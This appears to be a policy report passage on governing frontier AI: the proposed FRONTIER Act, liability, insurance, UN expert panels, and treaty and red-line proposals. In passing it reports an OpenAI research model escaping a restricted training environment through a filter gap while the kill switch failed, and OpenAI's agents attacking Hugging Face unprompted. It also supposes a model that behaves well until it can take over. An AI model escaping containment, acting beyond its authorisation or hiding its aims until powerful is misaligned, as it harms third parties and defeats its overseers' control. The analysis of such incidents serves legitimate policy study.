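Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July. The bill went to two House committees as H.R. 9925, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). It was still before Congress in October.

Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has several stages:

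1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, which requires written findings.
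4. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.
5. The company can challenge a final order in court, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and people who violate an order wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

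The bill also uses "imminent", but it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This seems to require only that the risk, not the disaster itself, exist now or soon. Read literally, the definition would cover the open-weight model in the example if 2% a year counts as a "material" risk. The rest of the definition closely follows California's, so the harm must still come from a single incident with a listed cause.

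| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Bill | Leaked proposal |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge |
| Required danger | Systemic risk | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of listed kinds |
| Unreleased models | Disputed | Covered | Internal use apparently covered |
| Courts | Can review the decision afterwards | Review final orders, with deference | Decide every question, without deference |

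The FRONTIER Act's time limits suit emergencies better than lasting dangers. Keeping a dangerous model off the market for ten years would take about 40 findings, and a new Secretary could let the order lapse. The Secretary also never has to act. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) points out that the bill gives officials no power to demand documents. Only the independent verifiers of the largest developers (roughly five companies) must refer an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce.

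The Secretary could issue a provisional order stopping a model for up to 45 days, during which a judge could review the order only on constitutional grounds. This power could be abused, since 45 days is long enough to spoil a product launch. But the Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, which would limit the damage from a baseless one.

The bill tries to deal with copies by extending an order to modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights and was working alone.

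### OpenAI's two pauses

While Congress considered these bills, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its own reinforcement learning on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach four weeks earlier.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model had reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports, and resumed on 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models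 After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different problem, but TechSpot writes that OpenAI's incident report links it to the escape.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the changes it had made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The failed kill switch matters to lawmakers too, because a legal order to stop a model does little if the developer's own controls don't work.

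OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to restart. The pauses show that a leading developer can halt its most valuable work within days and without a court order, which is evidence against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI paused without waiting for such an agreement.

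But the second pause lasted only 11 days. At the rate METR measures, the length of task that AI can handle grows by about 7% in that time, so the pause did little to weaken OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training may have freed some capacity for customers, which would have partly offset the lost training time.

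Both pauses also followed failures. It is much harder for a company to stop for a year over a danger that has not caused an incident, while its competitors continue, and two short pauses are weak evidence that any company would do so.

### State powers and the Public Citizen lawsuit

The strictest American state bills on frontier AI failed while more modest ones became law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have banned some releases. The laws that passed in California, New York and Illinois do not create a special power to suspend a model, so a state would have to use older, general laws to stop one.

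On 12 November 2026, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

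The best known of these laws, the Unfair Competition Law, allows a court to stop a company that "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice. Private plaintiffs must already have lost money or property to sue, but since 2023 California's Supreme Court has let an organisation count resources it spent responding to the practice. A nonprofit that has suffered a small loss can therefore sue to prevent a very large harm.

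Winning the lawsuit will be much harder. The leaders' warnings are evidence that they take the danger seriously, but not of how likely it is. The companies can also reply that these same leaders think leaving the technology to careless rivals would be more dangerous. California judges sometimes decline to apply this law when doing so would require them to make complicated economic policy, and halting frontier AI seems to be such a case. An order would also bind only the defendants, so developers in China could continue.

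The plaintiffs have one advantage over a government that must meet an imminence test. When California judges consider a temporary order, they weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. A possible catastrophe therefore counts in the plaintiffs' favor even if its probability is unknown, although they would still have to show why the court can't wait for a trial.

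The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would probably let a suit like this continue, because it leaves in place general state laws that do not target AI developers. Anthropic's draft federal proposal might have ended the suit, because, according to Hashim, it aimed to prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

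## Liability and insurance for harm that appears late

Courts can sometimes stop a company before it does harm, but more often they make it pay afterwards. Tort law, which decides when people can claim compensation for injuries, also regulates companies, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Officials don't have to forecast harms for this to work, which makes it attractive for AI. But it only works if victims can show who harmed them and the company still exists and can pay.

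### How liability replaces an official forecast

Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of damage, and a $10 million safeguard would cut its chance from 3% to 1%. The safeguard prevents $20 million of damage on average, so a developer that pays for its accidents will buy it. A regulator would need to estimate both percentages before it could sensibly order the safeguard. The developer has to estimate them too, but it knows its model better than anyone and loses money if it guesses badly.

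Under negligence law, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The victim has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which is difficult when nobody has settled what a careful AI developer does. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. US law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and wants courts to treat frontier AI similarly.

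Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until agencies regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it protects if it raises their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth. This concern is serious for everyday accidents but weaker for catastrophes, which ordinary insurance mostly doesn't cover.

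### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

If a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $100 million, or 1% of the expected damage. It would lose money by spending $200 million on a safeguard that removed the danger completely, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected damage. It would also gain nothing from making the disaster smaller, unless the damage fell below $100 billion.

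A loss of $10 trillion is conceivable. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. For smaller disasters, Trout (2025) concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, while many AI startups would go bankrupt. He was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could raise the money, but both have grown a lot since. The leading developers could therefore pay for a disaster at the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, and the solvency problem mainly concerns much larger disasters.

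### Late harm and missing defendants

Delay further reduces the amount a company can expect to pay. A startup with a 10% chance of disappearing each year has only a 12% chance of still existing in 20 years. Discounting also lowers the present value of any payment, and the managers who chose the precautions will probably have left by then.

Causation is also harder to prove. In most civil cases, a victim must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that ten in every 1,000 patients would normally get a late cancer diagnosis, and a medical chatbot raises this to 15. The chatbot caused five of the 15 late diagnoses, so each patient can show only a 33% chance that it caused theirs. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, every patient loses and the developer pays nothing.

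Courts have sometimes relaxed these rules. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court considered the claims of women who had developed tumours years after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Nobody could tell which company had made a particular mother's pills, so the court let the women recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This approach works less well for AI because models differ from one another in ways the pills did not.

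Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than harms like those from carbon emissions, because a particular AI system will often have caused them. He is probably right about a cyberattack by a company's own agents. Gradual harms are harder to trace. Trout asks whom anyone could sue for the decline of American newsrooms, which had many causes, including online advertising and social media algorithms. Gradual dependence on AI would raise the same question.

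### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) solves some of the problems of proof. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

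Victims still have to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but the Directive makes the last two easier to prove. Courts will presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctions in normal use. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* explains that courts will presume causation if the damage is of a kind the defect typically causes. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link when it is likely.

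The Directive is less clear about dangers that nobody understood in advance. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. But the Directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. A developer whose model caused a new kind of harm would rely on this defence against victims who cited recital 32.

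Victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. They also cannot sue more than ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to show symptoms, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The longer limit does not apply to accidents that happen late. If a model released in January 2027 exposes someone to a toxic substance in 2030 and the illness appears in 2045, the victim can still sue. If the same model first malfunctions and injures someone in 2038, it is too late. A substantial modification restarts the ten- or 25-year period, which helps people harmed by models that developers keep updating, but not people harmed by an old open-weight model that nobody maintains.

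Several kinds of harm fall outside the Directive:

- Purely economic losses, such as lost wages when AI replaces a worker, don't create liability by themselves. Neither do discrimination or breaches of privacy.
- Companies cannot claim, and nobody can claim for property used only for work. Hugging Face could not have used the Directive against OpenAI after the 2026 break-in, even if the model had been on the market.
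- Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of this by helping people sue under national rules on fault, including for discrimination. The Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. This would have made late harms easier to prove, but it would not have helped anyone collect from a bankrupt company. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

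### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages because the company risked a catastrophe it could never have paid for.

In the $10 trillion example, the company escapes $9.9 billion of the expected loss. If its model has a 20% chance of causing a near miss, damages of $49.5 billion would make up the difference. But if the chance is only 2%, the damages would need to be $495 billion, which the company can't pay either. With these figures, the scheme works fully only if near misses are at least about 100 times as likely as the catastrophe.

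Weil accepts that some dangers may give no such warning, and writes in a post for LawAI that his mechanism would not work for them. One example would be a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over. Companies might also train away the embarrassing small failures and leave the larger danger untouched. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil replies that damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm also reduces the large one. This is the right principle, but to apply it a court would need to know how the small and large harms are connected, which is close to the forecast that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

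Existing US law is another obstacle. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely be ten or more times the actual damage. A near miss that did $50 million of damage would usually justify less than $500 million in punitive damages. Very large awards would also give companies a reason to hide near misses while regulators are trying to get them to report more.

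### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear pool

Insurance premiums can make a company pay now for a distant danger. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's plan to require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer can also inspect the company and refuse to cover it until it improves. The drawback is moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else will pay.

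Trout, who works for a firm that helps insure AI, wants to require only a few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes, with policies of about $2 billion or more. They could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Ideally, they would set up a jointly owned insurer, which could also fund safety research. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He does not expect the ordinary market to supply much more than $500 million.

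For late harms, the type of insurance policy matters as much as its size. A "claims-made" policy pays only if the victim claims while the policy is running, whereas an "occurrence" policy pays for harm that happened during its term, even if the claim comes decades later. An insurance requirement that companies could meet with claims-made policies would do little for a victim whose illness appeared after the company had closed.

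The US nuclear industry has had a pooled scheme since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains how it works:

1. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
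3. A 5% surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, where the Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the cap on the industry's liability.
4. If that isn't enough, Congress has to consider further relief.

The scheme paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003, so it has handled claims that took decades. It also gives operators a reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors. But the public bears the worst losses because liability is capped. The Oxford Law Blogs proposal would instead make frontier AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them could not pay.

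| Who pays for $10 trillion of damage | Most that victims could collect | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One company worth $100 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| The same company with $20 billion of insurance | $120 billion | 1.2% |
| A pool the size of the nuclear one | $16.3 billion | 0.16% |
| Twelve companies worth $100 billion each, jointly liable | $1.2 trillion | 12% |

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company. None of these arrangements would come close to compensating the victims of a disaster on this scale, which would probably also wipe out much of the companies' value. Insurance and pooling are more useful for the inspections and shared research they pay for. An earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), proposed that the government insure the remaining losses and charge developers fees based on surveys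 of experts. But AI experts and superforecasters disagree so widely about extinction risk that the fees would depend heavily on whom the government asked.

### What insurers did in 2026

For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. But in January 2026, new standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. A contractor who uses AI for one cost estimate might lose cover for a later claim about the whole project, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 4,078 records of such exclusions by 31 July, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force.

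Those are regulatory filings, not policies, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the exclusions. In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Some insurers see an opportunity. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports that HSB, part of Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March.

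CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that companies will adopt less AI if they can't insure it. Insurers' new AI exclusions matter less for catastrophes, because policies already excluded most losses from war, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure.

### Can insurers price a harm with no record?

Insurers worry about AI partly because one error can produce thousands of claims at once and they have "little loss history to model" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to tell careful AI developers from careless ones. If they can't, both will pay the same premium, and the careful developers will gain nothing from their extra precautions.

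Trout replies that a crude price is better than none. Insurers can charge more for larger operations and riskier uses, which at least discourages companies from expanding too fast, and they can require particular safeguards. He also cites nuclear power, where a 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

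This is good evidence that insurers can sometimes judge a rare danger better than officials. But the 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may already have learned from that accident. Their losses were also capped. Trout finds that insurers do well with dangers they have recognised but badly with unrecognised ones, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Late harms are often unrecognised too. For example, asbestos claims on policies from decades earlier nearly ruined the Lloyd's of London insurance market in the early 1990s.

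### RAND's panel of 24 experts

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a RAND study published in March 2026, reports which measures experts think would help (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. Twenty-four US experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of measure over three rounds in January and February 2025.

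The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks as the most promising measures. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. The panel considered most of the 11 measures uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. An "uncertain" rating can mean that experts disagreed or that each was unsure, so it isn't evidence that a measure would fail.

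A panel of 24 can collect arguments and identify practical obstacles, but it can't show what AI experts in general believe. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on an evenly split question, and different experts could have ranked the measures differently. The answers also predate SB 53 and the break-ins of 2026. The panel considered comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and so far the federal government has produced only a voluntary accord. But Illinois made audits mandatory about 17 months after the panel finished, so at least one of the lowest-ranked measures was more feasible than its ranking suggested.

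## Scientific panels, treaties and red lines

Liability and national regulation are much weaker across borders. If the EU bars a developer from its market, it can keep training models in California or China, and an accident there could still harm Europeans. Governments have therefore tried to agree on the evidence, sign weak agreements they can tighten later, and prohibit a few things outright.

### Two panels that assess the evidence

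The governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. As Bengio and colleagues explain, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but an independent team of more than 30 writers decides what to publish. The list of countries in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

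The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review their findings. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

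| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC (climate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair leads an independent writing team; governments nominate advisers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel's elected bureau, from government and observer nominations |
| Policy advice | No specific recommendations | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" | Relevant but not prescriptive |
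| Uncertainty | Scenarios and forecasts | Lists of evidence gaps; broad consensus of members | Fixed scales for likelihood and confidence |
| Main reports | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs as needed | Every five to nine years |

Neither AI body may tell governments what to do, though their findings can come close to advice. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, went further when speaking for himself in September, telling diplomats in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that they faced "an unprecedented threat". He was entitled to say so as a scientist, but a government that dislikes the panel's findings can now call him a campaigner.

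The two bodies also handle uncertainty differently. The 2026 Safety Report draws on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, and describes it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. The UN panel lists questions that science can't yet answer, such as how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. The IPCC is stricter about wording and uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%. A similar scale would make the AI reports easier to compare, since one reader may take "plausible" to mean 2% and another 40%. The numbers for loss of control would still be judgements.

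### What the UN panel and the Global Dialogue have produced

By early December 2026, the panel had published a preliminary report and two thematic briefs. The preliminary report came out on 1 July, and the first full report is due in 2027, according to a UN press release (2026). In the preliminary report, the panel counts over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and finds little evidence about how well any of them work. It plans a separate brief on this subject.

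The first brief covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and appeared two months after OpenAI disclosed its role. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. Bengio said that all three conditions for loss of control (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and the opportunity) had come together in a real system. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is a sensible way to write about deep uncertainty, because readers often take "we don't know" to mean "probably not".

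Treaty drafters would also have to agree on a definition of loss of control, which the brief and the Safety Report define differently despite having the same chair. The brief defines it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The Safety Report uses the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack arguably met the brief's definition for a few days, but it clearly did not meet the Safety Report's, since people stopped it.

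The second brief, on helping countries build their own AI capacity, reports that safety protections are easier to get around in some languages with little training data (*Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, UN innovation network, UNIN, entry dated 20 November). A model that passes its tests in English may therefore be less safe in those languages.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the forum where governments discuss the panel's work. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after the UN (2026) had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and the meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The recurring themes were human rights, the protection of children, and unequal access to AI, computing power and skills. The next session is planned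 for May 2027 in New York. The Dialogue has no power to regulate, and its agenda reflects most countries' desire for greater access to AI. That makes it a poor place to negotiate limits on frontier models, but governments that depend on other countries' models have few other places to be heard.

The panel's independence has already been challenged. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties don't show that any finding is wrong, and the September brief criticized OpenAI. They still matter, because the panel has no power and depends entirely on people believing its findings.

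### What the climate panel's timetable would cost

The IPCC completed its fifth assessment in 2014 and its sixth in 2023. That pace is tolerable for the climate, which changes slowly compared with the research on it, but it would be too slow to be useful for AI. By METR's measurements, the best language model of early 2019 could handle tasks that take a person about two seconds. By March 2025, the best model could handle tasks that take about an hour, roughly 1,800 times as long. Even a panel that reported in 2019 and again six years later would not have assessed any of the developments in between, including ChatGPT, until 2025.

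Even a year is a long time between reports. The Safety Report's judgement that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control was about five months old when news of the Hugging Face attack broke. The attack doesn't refute that judgement, but an official who consulted the report in August would have found nothing about the most relevant event of the year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the report, had foreseen this problem. In October 2025, their *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explained why they were publishing the first of two short updates between editions.

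Faster reports are also easier for governments to disown. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which takes years of preparation and a week or more of argument, but afterwards they find it awkward to deny what they approved. No government has approved any of the text in either AI report. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former UN negotiator for developing countries, describes this as a balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and warns that institutions that lose it "lose authority and wither". Panels could get some of both if governments approved a few core findings every year or two and left the experts free to publish briefs in between.

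### How the ozone agreements became stricter

The ozone layer agreements are the usual example of treaties that started weak but worked. They dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone protecting people from ultraviolet light.

In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research, share data and meet again, but they set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole.

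| Decision | Limit on the main CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | None |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 50% of the 1986 level by the late 1990s |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 |

The protocol could become stricter this quickly because of three provisions:

- Expert panels on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology must report at least every four years.
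- Once a chemical is on the list, the parties can "adjust" its limits. They try for consensus, but a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries is enough. The new limit then binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.
- Parties may not trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stay outside. This made it expensive to refuse to join.

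Governments gave up their veto over how fast to act on chemicals the treaty already covers, but adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The adjustment rule is the most useful part for an AI treaty to copy. The Montreal Protocol took over 15 months to enter into force after it was signed, which is fast for a treaty. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow about 20-fold in that time, compared with about threefold during the six months' notice for an adjustment. An AI treaty might fix a duty to report large training runs in its text and let the parties adjust what counts as large.

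### Where AI differs from CFCs

CFCs were easy to measure because factories made them by the tonne and a kilogram did the same damage whoever released it. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, but the damage a unit of compute could do keeps changing as algorithms improve. Inspectors could find data centres by their size and electricity use, but could not tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

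Substitutes made the ozone agreements affordable. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could sell replacement chemicals and came to support strict limits. A company that gives up a more capable general model has nothing equivalent to sell. Specialised systems are a partial substitute, and the UNIN page notes that they have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. But they won't satisfy a company whose investors expect it to automate most office work.

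The comparison holds up well on the number of producers. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Two governments could therefore agree on limits covering nine-tenths of this capacity. A few countries also control the critical inputs for AI chips, and a ban on selling chips to countries that stayed outside the agreement could work like the protocol's trade rule. This advantage will shrink if cheaper training lets more developers catch up.

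The biggest difference between limiting AI and phasing out the CFCs in spray cans is AI's military value. Many officials in Washington and Beijing think that falling behind in AI might lose them a war, a concern that generals did not have about giving up spray cans. The UN panel is not allowed to study military AI because its founding resolution confines it to the non-military domain. Nuclear arms treaties show that rivals can limit weapons they value highly, but rivals usually agreed to those limits after both sides had many such weapons and could count the other's.

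### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding AI treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, but signing alone does not bind them. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

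Parties to the convention must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must require risk and impact assessments, let people challenge decisions that significantly affect their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country may choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence and most research and development before release, and countries need not apply it to national security.

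The AI convention is closer to the Vienna Convention of 1985 than to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which is not a fault in itself. But it has no counterpart to Montreal's adjustment rule, because it sets no limits that a majority could later tighten, and an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. Its exemptions for research and defence also exclude most of the settings in which loss of control might begin.

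### What a red line would have to specify

A red line is something nobody may do, whatever the benefits. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Ressa announced the call at the UN, and Bengio signed it, months before they became co-chairs of the UN panel. The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments, but the organisers suggested several, including bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission. With less than a month left, governments have not reached an agreement.

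Bans on human conduct are easier to obey than bans on what a model does. A state can order its officers never to let software launch a missile, but a developer can break a ban on model behavior by accident. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the company never told them to. A workable ban would therefore have to apply to an earlier step that people control, such as testing a model's hacking skills, with its filters off, on a computer that has any route to the internet.

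Somebody outside the company or country must also be able to check whether a red line has been crossed. Two weapons treaties show why. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit declared sites and have confirmed the destruction of the declared stockpiles. They did not prevent Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined, but they gave other governments evidence to act on. For AI, inspectors would need access to computing records and test results without copying the model's weights. Most countries could not supply such inspectors today. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for sharing information about incidents and near misses, which is easier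 than verification.

Critics object that governments will agree only on lines that nobody wants to cross, or on words vague enough to mean anything, and that companies will treat everything short of the line as permitted. Both problems occur with other prohibitions, and the answer is to add ordinary rules for conduct that falls short of the line. A more serious objection is that a permanent ban based on poor evidence could outlaw something useful, and no majority vote could correct it. This is a reason to set few red lines and to limit them to acts whose benefits are small. Letting software decide on its own to start a nuclear war has no obvious benefit, but automated AI research could have large ones.

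### Groups facing a threshold they cannot see

Agreement on a line may depend on how precisely people know where the danger starts. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), using 400 German students in groups of ten. The game worked like this:

1. Each player received ten cheap chips, worth €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, worth €1 each.
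2. Every chip that a player contributed to a common pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players.
3. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, everyone lost €15.
4. Players could announce targets and pledges, but nothing held them to their word.

In some groups, players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In others, they knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. The others contributed far too little to avoid the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20 in some groups, made little difference.

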